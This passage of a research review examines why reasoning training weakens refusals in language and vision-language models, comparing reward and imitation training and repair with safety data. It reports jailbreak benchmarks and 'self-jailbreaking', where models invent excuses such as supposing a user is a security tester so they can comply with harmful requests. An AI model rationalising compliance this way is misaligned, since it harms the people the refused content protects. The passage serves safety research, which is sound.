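The MM-Eureka results fit this description. Meng and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter model and its base model eight times on each maths problem. Training made the model more reliable on problems that the base model sometimes solved, but hardly changed the number of problems left unsolved after all eight attempts.

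From the formula for p*, Cho and colleagues derive the change in the probability of a safe response:

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Here w is the weight exp(g/β), E[w] is its average over the starting model's paths, and Cov(s, w) is the covariance of safety and weight. The covariance is negative if unsafe paths tend to earn more reward. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. The theorem states this result as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof shows that the two sides are equal.

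Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Let every refusal be safe and every compliant response unsafe, and set β to 1. If only compliance earns the reward, its weight is exp(1), or about 2.72, while the weight of refusal is exp(0), or 1. The new probability of refusal is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72) ≈ 0.77

The covariance formula gives the same result. Dividing the covariance, −0.155, by the average weight, 1.172, gives a fall in safety of about 0.13. The penalty stops the fall there, as the table shows.

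| Probability of refusal | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 |

If neither path earns a reward, both weights are 1 and the model still refuses with probability 0.9. Cho and colleagues expect this when a reward is well designed and is zero outside its target task. For example, a program that checks maths answers should not score a harmful response higher than a refusal.

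The formula also implies that training makes refusals less likely but never impossible. Ghosal and colleagues likewise argue that safe behaviour remains latent in reasoning models. They sampled up to 20 possible next steps in R1-Onevision's reasoning under attack, and even the safest fell below their safety threshold. After they inserted the phrase "Wait, think safely", two samples were enough to find a safe step. Using this method whenever reasoning became unsafe cut the average attack success rate from 44.01% to 5.30%.

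This recovery also occurs without reinforcement learning. The same method reduced the rate on MM-SafetyBench from 58.14% to 7.91% for LLaVA-CoT, which was trained only by imitation. Refusals can evidently become rare after either kind of training and still be recoverable.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof treats each prompt as a separate training problem, which assumes that a model can change its response to one prompt without changing its responses to others. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves geometry answers may also change how the model responds to a request for malware.

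The maths training sets also contain no harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them. The theorem therefore makes no prediction about whether responses to these requests will change. It would predict no change if a harmful request were in the training set and every response to it received zero reward.

Training on one subject can affect performance in others. Meng and colleagues trained their smaller model only on maths, but its score rose from 54% to 65% in biology and from 45% to 56% in physics. Side effects can also be harmful. The larger model's score on one set of geometry problems fell from 74.0 to 56.7 after the first training stage, then recovered to 70.2 after a second stage with more geometry and a KL penalty. Refusals might therefore change too, although these results don't show that they do.

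How far refusals fall also depends on the strength of the penalty, β. The example above uses a β of 1, while Cho and colleagues used 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter one. With a β of 0.1, the probability of refusal in the example would fall from 90% to 0.04%. With a β of 0.001, it would fall just as far even if compliance earned the reward only 1% of the time.

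Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the change in safety, which is the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of distance. In the example with a β of 1, the limit is 0.44 and the actual change is 0.13. As β approaches zero, the limit rises to 3, which is too high to be informative because the probability of a safe response cannot change by more than 1.

Real training would not follow these numbers exactly, because it usually stops before reaching the theoretical optimum, and because GRPO rescales the rewards and applies the penalty to each token. But at the settings in use, the theoretical protection comes almost entirely from refusal and compliance earning the same reward.

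The format reward in the vision-language recipes could create such a preference because it does not depend on a correct answer. Suppose a training set included the harmful request in the example. If compliant responses followed the format and earned 0.5, while short apologies ignored it and earned nothing, the probability of refusal would fall from 0.9 to 0.85 with a β of 1. The maths sets contain no such requests, but a model trained on them could still learn to start every response with reasoning, including responses to harmful requests that it would otherwise have started with an apology. The theorem does not address this possibility because it covers only rewards for correctness.

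### Text models trained by reward and by imitation

Cho and colleagues compared eight text-only reasoning models with the models they came from. Six of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning on maths or code. The other two, s1.1 and OpenThinker, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

Each model received 1,418 harmful text requests from five collections, 1,000 of them from BeaverTails. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. Both models in a pair received the same short prompt, which ended with an instruction to think step by step. This comparison therefore avoids the unequal templates that complicate the five-pair vision-language study.

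On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after imitation. The table gives the results for each pair, and its last column shows the change over all 1,418 requests, calculated from the published rates for the five collections.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, % | Change on all requests, points |
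|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reward, maths | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, maths | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 |
| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, code | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 |
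| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | Reward, maths | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, maths | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 |
| Cho and colleagues' REINFORCE model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, maths | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 |

The average improvement after reinforcement learning comes entirely from the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model is not the instruction-tuned version and already responded harmfully to most BeaverTails requests, so training had few refusals to weaken. In the other four pairs, the attack success rate rose by an average of 2.4 points.

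At least one of these increases is too large to be due to chance. Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gave 58 more harmful responses to the 1,000 BeaverTails requests than its starting model did, a rise of 5.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points if the two samples were independent. Harm scores from a second judge, on a scale of 0 to 4, also rose on BeaverTails, from 1.09 to 1.35.

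Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning maintains safety. However, they pooled all six pairs and tested only whether safety worsened on average, so the large improvements in the Qwen2.5-Math pairs offset smaller losses in the others. A more accurate conclusion is that reinforcement learning caused small safety losses in models that had learned to refuse, while imitation caused much larger ones.

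The comparison is clearest for the three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The attack success rate rose by 4.0 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning, 15.2 for OpenThinker and 34.3 for s1.1. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also links a loss of safety in text models to training on harmless reasoning examples.

But the model trained by reinforcement learning improved the least at maths. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, its score rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, while s1.1 reached 91.6% and OpenThinker 93.2%. On AIME24, a harder competition test, its score rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the other two reached 53.3% and 60.0%. The reinforcement learning run may have preserved safety partly because it changed the model so little.

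Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo is some evidence against this explanation. Its MATH500 score rose by 13.6 points, while its attack success rate rose by only 2.6. But its starting model had only been pretrained, so we can learn little from it about refusals that came from safety training. The strongest test would compare two models with the same starting point and similar reasoning gains, one trained by reward and the other by imitation.

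### Vision-language models trained by reward

The seven-pair study by Lou and colleagues appears to support Cho and colleagues. LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka, the two models trained mainly with rule-based rewards, changed least in the tests. Most of the models whose training included imitation became clearly less safe.

However, that study did not test plain requests, and it used the version of MM-Eureka built on InternVL2.5-8B. Meng and colleagues describe the training recipe for models built on Qwen2.5-VL, so the InternVL version may have been trained differently.

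The Qwen version is the best evidence for the reward hypothesis. Its training applies reinforcement learning directly to an instruction-tuned model, without first teaching the model to imitate written-out reasoning. Fang and colleagues still found that the model became much more harmful on plain requests.

On MM-SafetyBench, the trained model's final answers became more harmful mainly on requests that the base model almost always handled safely. The average harmfulness rating rose from 0.04 to 2.03 for illegal activity, from 0.30 to 2.29 for fraud and from 0.84 to 3.34 for malware. It did not change for financial advice, where the base model already averaged 4.04.

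R1-Onevision has the same base model as MM-Eureka-Qwen but learned mostly by imitation. On the same plain requests from MM-SafetyBench, with trace and answer judged together, its rating rose by 2.10 points, compared with 1.69 for MM-Eureka-Qwen, which was trained by reward alone. MM-Eureka-Qwen's increase was therefore about 80% of R1-Onevision's on MM-SafetyBench, and it was about 60% on plain requests from FigStep. In the text models, reinforcement learning caused an increase only about an eighth as large as s1.1's and a quarter as large as OpenThinker's. The two studies measure harm differently, so these fractions are only roughly comparable, but they suggest very different conclusions about the effect of rewards.

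The unequal prompts in Fang and colleagues' study may explain part of the disagreement. MM-Eureka-Qwen may also have changed more during training. Its 7-billion-parameter version gained about 11 points on its developers' test of maths and science, while the two models that Cho and colleagues trained from instruction-tuned Qwen models had nearly the same MATH500 scores as before. If side effects grow with the amount of learning, both results could be right. The format reward could also have contributed to the disagreement, since Cho and colleagues' theory doesn't include one.

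Finally, the vision-language model's refusals may have been more fragile to begin with. Cho and colleagues started from text-only models, so their results do not show whether safety training survives equally well in a model that also processes images.

### The same model trained three ways

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same vision-language model separately by reward and by imitation, then measures the safety of each version. Meng and colleagues have already done the training such an experiment needs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same maths problems in three ways: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, and supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. They tested all three versions on maths and science but did not measure safety.

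| Training | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 58.4 | 45.4 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 61.2 | 57.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 59.2 | 46.0 | 62.2 | 61.2 | 57.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 64.5 |

These models would suit a safety test well. The worked solutions in the training set come from textbooks and exam papers, and a language model only translated and polished them. Models trained to imitate these solutions would therefore have picked up fewer habits from another company's chatbot than LLaVA-CoT or R1-Onevision did. Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning the most here, the reverse of the text-model comparison, so if safety changed only slightly, it would be hard to argue that this was because the model had learned little.

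If every model used the same template and only the one trained by reinforcement learning answered more plain harmful requests than the base model, that would strongly support the hypothesis that rewarding only correct answers weakens refusals. If refusals instead weakened more after imitation training, that would extend Cho and colleagues' main result to vision-language models.

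## Does training without safety examples wear away earlier safety training?

Another proposed cause, which applies to training by imitation as well as training with rewards, is that further training changes weights a model uses to refuse harmful requests, and nothing restores them if the new data contain no refusals. Experiments on text models support much of this explanation. Training on a thousand harmless reasoning examples can make a safe model comply with most harmful requests, and adding 50 safety examples prevents most of this effect. The retrained models can still identify harmful requests when asked, so they seem to have become less likely to refuse rather than less able to recognise harm.

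### How harmless training can weaken refusals

The problem is older than the current reasoning models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two text models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on several kinds of data. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ten examples with no toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect on both models tested. Training on ordinary datasets of helpful answers, including one of instructions about images, also weakened safety, though less.

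Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old learning. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which a model trained only to help may become more likely to comply with any request, including harmful ones.

Either could follow from the way fine-tuning works. Training on a question u with an example answer a moves the weights in the direction that makes a more likely. To a first approximation, one such step changes the model's tendency to refuse a harmful request x by

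change in log p(refusal | x) ≈ η · ⟨ ∇ log p(a | u), ∇ log p(refusal | x) ⟩

where η is the size of the step. Each ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that most increases the probability after it, and the angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree. If the geometry answer and the refusal depend on separate weights, the result is zero. If they pull shared weights in opposite directions, it is negative, and the refusal becomes less likely. A safety example would usually push refusals back up.

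The hypothesis therefore holds only if training on the harmless data makes the model less likely to refuse and nothing else in the training offsets that effect. The lack of safety examples explains only why the effect is not offset.

### What the reasoning datasets contain

None of the ten datasets that supplied LLaVA-CoT's questions is a safety dataset, and Xu and colleagues filtered out GPT-4o's refusals. About 70,000 of the questions are general, and 29,000 cover science and geometry. The training therefore taught Llama 3.2 Vision to answer every question in the set, and it could change all of the model's weights.

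The search procedure in *Mulberry* ran until it reached the correct answer. A refusal could count as correct only if the reference answer was a refusal, so the 260,000 traces probably contain few or no refusals.

Yang and colleagues describe the 155,000 R1-Onevision examples as covering science, maths, charts and general real-world scenes. They adapted many of them from the LLaVA-OneVision collection. Their categories don't include safety, though a few examples could still contain refusals by DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reasoning.

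All three datasets fit the hypothesis, but a lack of safety examples can't explain why LLaVA-CoT lost far more safety than LlamaV-o1 in the seven-pair study. Both have the same base model, and LlamaV-o1 reuses the same examples, so something else must determine how much the training weakens refusals.

How much safety a model loses may depend on how closely the training text resembles its own writing. The search that produced the Mulberry data used Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL-7B, but not LLaVA-NeXT. If this resemblance protected refusals, the Llama and Qwen2-VL versions of Mulberry should both have stayed relatively safe. In the five-pair study, the Llama version kept most of its refusals on plain requests, but the Qwen2-VL version became far more harmful.

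### Models that reason their way past a refusal

The clearest evidence that harmless reasoning data can undo refusals comes from text-only models. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (October 2025), Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and their base models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plain harmful requests. They limited each reasoning trace to 500 tokens.

Attack success rates were below 5% for the base models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. GPT-5 rated only the final answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, so a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail would count. This threshold makes the reasoning models' rates hard to compare with those in the vision-language studies, but the base models stayed below 5% under the same rule.

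Very little training was enough. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples about science, maths and puzzles, and the 7-billion-parameter version still reached 80.2%.

Yong and Bach also report the pattern in two models that they list as trained only by reinforcement learning. One, a Nemotron model, started from a DeepSeek model already trained by imitation, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The result for the other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is harder to reconcile with the small losses that Cho and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. The low threshold for harm may explain part of the difference.

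Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for traces in which a model identifies a request as harmful, then produces an unfounded reason to comply. For example, when s1.1-7B was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, its trace noted the problem but suggested, with no basis in the request, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other traces treated a request as fiction, made up a legal exception or cited a possible benefit.

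Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for phrases common in these excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", and found none, so the model did not simply copy the excuses.

To count self-jailbreaking, they had GPT-5 label individual sentences in the traces. They checked its labels against their own for 250 traces. About 94% of the traces GPT-5 flagged did contain self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93% of the traces that contained it. Depending on the model, GPT-5 identified self-jailbreaking in the traces before 20% to 60% of harmful answers.

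### Do the models still know that a request is harmful?

Yong and Bach found that in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its reasoning trace. This figure partly reflects how they defined self-jailbreaking, because they instructed GPT-5 to look for models that understood the harm and rationalised it away.

In a separate, more informative test, the researchers asked the reasoning models directly whether each StrongREJECT request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. However, every request in the set is harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The test shows that the models recognize nearly all of these requests as harmful, but not that they can still distinguish them from harmless ones.

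The researchers also looked for the change in s1.1-7B's internal activations. They gave its base model pairs of opposite instructions, such as to always help or always decline, and recorded its activations as it responded to safety-related questions. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a "compliance direction", a pattern of activity associated with helping. They found a second direction, for perceived harmfulness, in a similar way, using instructions to label requests safe or unsafe.

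At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the base model's activity pointed strongly away from compliance, while that of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. The shift was therefore present before s1.1-7B wrote any justification for complying.

The excuses then strengthened it. In 102 hand-checked cases, the researchers stopped the model after a self-jailbreaking sentence and regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse. They compared how the original and excuse-free sentences changed the internal scores.

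| Sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse must have caused the difference. But the table measures internal activity, not the share of final answers that became safe.

Together, these results fit a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better than simple forgetting. The model still appears to detect that a request is harmful, but this has less influence on its response. The obedience experiment by Qi and colleagues also fits this account, since ten examples seem too few to erase a model's ability to detect harm but were enough to change its responses.

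### Excuses in vision-language models

Lou and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call self-deception. In one example from FigStep, the image contains a numbered list with a heading about finding hired killers. The model fills in the list but introduces the entries as fictional and for entertainment. In two examples from MM-SafetyBench, the model describes its instructions as hypothetical and educational. In one of these, it also describes the activity as illegal and dangerous.

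The pattern closely resembles the one in the text models, but Lou and colleagues give only examples of it and don't report how often it occurs. The printed disclaimers also appear in the responses, and a disclaimer placed around harmful instructions may be a stylistic habit. Showing that the disclaimer led the model to comply would require something like the regeneration experiment above.

Scoring traces and answers separately gives a rough estimate of how often a visibly harmful trace precedes a harmful answer. On MM-SafetyBench, only 2% to 10% of the harmful answers from five reasoning models followed a safe trace. On FigStep, 36% to 66% did, so many of those failures happened without harmful text in the reasoning. Some of those traces may still have contained an excuse for answering, because a judge could rate a mistaken but innocent reading of the request as safe.

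Removing the reasoning trace is a more direct test of self-jailbreaking. When Ghosal and colleagues made their models skip the reasoning, the average attack success rate was still about 70% of its original level, even though the models could not write a justification for complying. If self-jailbreaking were the main cause in these models, the rate should have fallen much further.

### Erased, or rarely chosen?

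A model that seldom refuses may have lost the ability to refuse, or may still have it but rarely use it. The repeated-sampling test by Ghosal and colleagues, described earlier for R1-Onevision, helps distinguish these possibilities. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave the same result as R1-Onevision. Under a HADES image attack, even the best of 20 candidate next steps fell short of the safety threshold, but after the words "Wait, think safely", as few as two candidates were enough to pass it.

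The numbers give some sense of how rare safe steps were. If each candidate had an independent probability p of being safe, the probability that all 20 would fail is

(1 − p)²⁰

If p were 14%, all twenty attempts would still fail about one time in twenty. Twenty failures at a single point in a trace are therefore consistent with a safe step being uncommon but far from impossible. Similar failures across many requests would imply a much lower p. With the reminder, p must have been far higher, since even at 50%, two attempts would produce at least one safe step only 75% of the time.

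Mentioning safety mattered more than interrupting the reasoning. "Wait, think again" and a prompt to rethink step by step did not bring the reasoning above the threshold, while versions with the word "safely" did. The researchers had GPT-4 propose the candidate phrases after reading unsafe traces from the same four benchmarks they later used to test the method. The chosen phrase may therefore work less well on other kinds of attack.

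The experiment shows that the models can still produce a safe step, but the reminder also specifies what kind of step to produce. A model without any safety training might follow the same reminder. Running the test on such a model would show how much of the recovery depends on the base model's original training.

Yong and Bach strengthened the perceived-harmfulness direction inside s1.1-7B immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence, without giving the model a verbal hint. When they left the direction unchanged, the model went on to outline the harmful activity about 90% of the time. The more they strengthened it, the more often the model refused. The direction came from the base model, so the reasoning model must still use a similar internal signal.

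Adding excuses generated by the reasoning model s1.1-7B to the original harmful requests got past its base model's refusals. The excuses also worked on safety-trained models from another family. The weakness to plausible excuses therefore existed before reasoning training, but after that training the model began to generate the excuses itself.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

If missing safety examples caused the loss, including some should prevent it. Yong and Bach tested this by repeating the s1.1-7B training with the same base model, settings, and 1,000 reasoning examples, but they added a small number of safety examples. These came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about usage policies before it responds.

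Adding 50 safety examples, less than 5% of the training mixture, reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%. A Llama-based model showed a similar effect. The table gives attack success rates without and with the 50 examples.

| Test | Llama-based 8B model | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 81.7 → 8.1 | 80.2 → 4.9 |
| Requests put in the past tense | 89.4 → 17.2 | 88.6 → 16.8 |
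| Adaptive attack | 87.2 → 16.7 | 85.4 → 14.3 |
| Start of a compliant answer supplied | 93.8 → 14.4 | 92.1 → 14.6 |
| WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks | 94.1 → 24.6 | 90.7 → 19.7 |

The safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, which may be why disguised requests still succeeded more often. Using all 1,000 examples helped little. The Llama model reached 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak.

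So few safety examples can work because they directly train the model to refuse, while maths and science examples affect refusals only incidentally. In the approximation above, 50 safety examples could offset 1,000 harmless ones if each safety example had, on average, 20 times as much effect on refusals as a harmless one.

Yong and Bach report no loss of reasoning ability on MATH-500 or on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Neither test measures whether the model has begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

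In about 37% of the safer model's safe responses, the trace still contained self-jailbreaking, but the model refused despite its own excuses for complying. Its internal compliance score had fallen, which suggests that a model's general readiness to help matters more than the excuses. Excuses may mainly sway models that are already inclined to comply.

### Repairing vision-language models with TiS

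Lou and colleagues added safety training after reasoning training instead of mixing the two. Their dataset, TiS ("Think in Safety"), takes questions from two existing image-safety datasets, VLGuard and SPA-VL. DeepSeek-R1 used a caption of each image, the original response and written safety rules to generate reasoning that led to a suitable response. Another DeepSeek model and human annotators filtered the results.

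The published size of TiS is 4,394 examples, but the category counts add up to 3,417. The difference is 977, the same as the number of examples labelled safe, so the published total probably counts the safe examples twice. The other 2,440 examples cover 12 kinds of harm.

The table compares the repaired models with the models before repair, their original bases, and versions trained on the TiS answers without the reasoning. Lower scores are safer on the first three tests, and higher scores are safer on SIUO.

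| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 67.20 | 66.49 | 12.50 | 29.94 |
| R1-Onevision | 72.20 | 79.57 | 32.14 | 17.31 |
| R1-Onevision with TiS | 15.80 | 21.79 | 0.00 | 71.26 |
| R1-Onevision with TiS answers only | 20.80 | 16.37 | 0.00 | 63.47 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (base) | 55.80 | 38.45 | 5.71 | 37.13 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 84.80 | 72.26 | 33.57 | 26.95 |
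| LLaVA-CoT with TiS | 12.20 | 8.87 | 0.00 | 74.85 |
| LLaVA-CoT with TiS answers only | 28.60 | 6.67 | 2.14 | 67.66 |

The MM-SafetyBench results for the two repaired models may be swapped. The breakdown of traces and answers implies rates of 8.87% for R1-Onevision and 21.79% for LLaVA-CoT, the reverse of the main results. Either way, both rates fell by more than 50 points.

Training on the answers alone, without the safety reasoning, made the models much safer and produced most of the improvement. The reasoning helped on FigStep and SIUO, but on MM-SafetyBench both models did slightly better without it. Lou and colleagues note that training on answers alone tended to produce short refusals with no reasoning or useful explanation.

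R1-Onevision's MSSBench score rose from 48.94% to 66.31% after the repair. A model that always refused would score only about 50%, so R1-Onevision did not simply learn to refuse everything. LLaVA-CoT improved less, from 51.67% to 59.17%. Lou and colleagues report that the repaired models still write coherent reasoning traces, but correct answers on a maths or science test would be stronger evidence that the models can still reason.

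### Limited transfer to everyday risks

Deng and colleagues applied TiS to both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on DailySafe, where an earlier step makes ordinary tasks dangerous. The percentages below are the shares of conversations in which each model responded safely and gave useful help.

| Model | Safe, % | Helpful, % |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 2.91 → 7.86 | 3.93 → 6.15 |
| Thinking | 6.15 → 7.69 | 8.38 → 5.98 |

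With TiS, the Thinking version had about three more safe conversations out of 195 and four or five fewer helpful ones. VLGuard, one of the datasets behind TiS, lowered the safety rate of both versions and reduced helpfulness to 0.34%, less than one conversation in the whole test.

A model can learn to refuse a request for malware without learning that a chopping board used for raw chicken needs washing. The DailySafe results therefore show a limit to how broadly TiS improves safety. They are little help in explaining the original regression, because in them the Thinking version was no less safe than the Instruct version before the extra training.

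### Why a successful repair does not prove the cause

Yong and Bach's repair experiment is the stronger causal test of the two because it compares training runs that share a base model, reasoning data and settings, but differ in whether they include safety examples. In that recipe, the loss of safety clearly depended on leaving those examples out.

Adding safety examples would probably reduce harmful answers whether refusals had weakened through forgetting, a greater readiness to help, a new output format or a reward for correct answers. A reduction therefore doesn't show that the harmless data eroded the earlier safety training.

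Another problem with using TiS as evidence is that it made the models much safer than their bases. R1-Onevision's FigStep rate was only 5 points above its base's before the repair and more than 50 points below it afterwards. Most of that improvement must be new safety behaviour, since reasoning training had reduced safety so little on this test.

The three-word reminder used by Ghosal and colleagues also reduced attack success rates to about 5% on average, without any new training. Average reasoning accuracy barely changed, from 63.51% to 63.46%. So even if adding safety data repairs a model, that doesn't show that the lack of such data caused the regression.

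A better test of erosion would measure how quickly safety returns. Researchers could give the same reasoning training to an instruction-tuned model that already refuses harmful requests and to the pretrained model it was built from, which has had no safety training. They could then gradually add safety examples to both. If the instruction-tuned model needed far fewer examples to become safe, much of its earlier safety training must have survived. If both needed about the same number, the reasoning data had probably erased it.

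## Do long chains of thought draw attention away from the image and the harm?

A third proposed cause acts while a model is writing its response. Reasoning models write more before they answer, which leaves less attention for the image and the request, so the model might lose track of what made the request dangerous. Several studies have found that attention to the image falls during long reasoning and that reasoning models make more mistakes about what a picture shows. Those studies did not test safety, so the link to harmful compliance is an inference. Experiments that cut the reasoning short suggest that length is not the main cause.

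### How a growing trace competes with the image

A vision-language model writes one token at a time. Before each new token, its attention layers give every earlier token a score for relevance, including the tokens that represent the image. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, and the sum covers the earlier tokens. The weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. They add up to 1, and every token added to the reasoning trace takes a share of that total. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) uses this to explain why early visual evidence becomes harder for a model to reuse as the text grows.

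Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and every token has the same attention score. After 100 reasoning tokens, the image gets 1,000 of 1,100 shares, or 91% of the attention. After 2,000 reasoning tokens, it gets 33%. The request's share shrinks in the same proportion, from about 1.8% to 0.7% if the request is 20 tokens long.

In a real model, attention scores depend on what each token contains, so attention is not uniform. If image tokens score 3 higher than reasoning tokens, each image token gets about 20 times the weight of a reasoning token, since exp(3) is about 20, and that is enough to offset most of the dilution.

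| Reasoning tokens written | Image share, equal scores | Image share, image tokens score 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 67% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 91% |

Each layer also has many attention heads, which calculate their weights separately, so a few heads can keep attending strongly to the image while the average falls. And once the model has written in its trace that a bottle contains bleach, it can get that fact from the trace instead of the image. A falling share of attention to the image therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

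### What happens to visual attention

Attention to the image declines during reasoning in the models that researchers have measured. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model from 2024. The model's attention to the image was still substantial one-eighth of the way through its reasoning. In the attention maps for several cases, it had largely faded after about 20% of the tokens.

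They also removed the image partway through the reasoning and had the model finish from its own text. The test used maths questions with pictures, excluding the 30.9% that the model could answer from the text alone. Accuracy was 43.1% when the image stayed and 40.9% when it was removed halfway through. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the later stages, but the same result would appear if the model had written down everything it needed by the halfway point. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) helps to separate these explanations. In that study, visual attention fell to negligible levels as reasoning went on. Showing the image again at regular intervals raised it at once and improved the reasoning, and prompting the model to look back at the image also helped. Neither step should have made much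 difference if the trace had already held all the useful information. *Remember-R1* (2026) describes the same kind of forgetting, with an example that tracks visual attention across two responses to one question.

Comparing models before and after reasoning training shows more directly what the training changes. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models on five perception tests. All eight hallucinated more than their base models, describing or relying on things the image did not show. In an analysis of attention, the reasoning model gave less weight to the image and more to the instruction than the base model did. Making it reason for longer increased both differences.

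The extra attention to the instruction does not fit simple dilution, which would reduce attention to the image and the instruction in the same proportion. It is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that long chains draw attention away from the harm, because a harmful request typed by the user is part of the instruction and would presumably get more attention too. However, the questions tested were harmless, and models could attend to harmful requests differently.

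### Length and mistakes about pictures

Differences in response length are too small to explain which reasoning models misread pictures most. On the perception questions that Liu and colleagues collected, R1-Onevision answered 55.7% correctly and MM-Eureka's Qwen version 62.0%. R1-Onevision was also the less safe of the two in the five-pair safety study. But its responses to the perception questions averaged 163 tokens, compared with 140 for MM-Eureka. In the equal-score example above, that difference would lower the image's share of attention only from 88% to 86%. OpenVLThinker's responses were longer still, averaging 188 tokens, but its accuracy of 59.2% was between those of the other two models.

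Liu and colleagues also changed the length of a single model's reasoning. One method was a hard limit on tokens, and another added the word "Wait" to make the model continue. A third altered the model's internal activations directly. They averaged the activations for long traces and for short ones, took the difference d, and added a multiple of it at each layer:

new activation = old activation + α · d

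A positive α lengthened the reasoning and a negative α shortened it. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. It peaked at shorter lengths on perception questions than on maths questions, which fits the idea that long reasoning can interfere with perception. But an empty trace gave worse results than normal reasoning on both kinds of question.

Liu and colleagues studied only models built on Qwen2.5-VL and did not retrain any of them, so they describe their conclusions about training as observational. They found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone hallucinated less than models that had also learned by imitation. The text-only safety results of Cho and colleagues rank the two approaches in the same order, but this agreement could come from how much each method changes a model rather than from attention.

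### Why a missed detail need not produce a harmful answer

The largest safety losses occur on plain requests, which have no image, so reduced attention to the image cannot explain those losses. R1-Onevision also remained less safe than its base model when captions replaced the images.

Image attacks pose a different problem for the hypothesis. In FigStep, the prohibited subject appears only in the picture. A model that lost that information completely could not write harmful instructions on the subject, and an answer about something else would probably count as safe. Forgetting could make the attack succeed only if the model retained the subject but lost the caution that should go with it.

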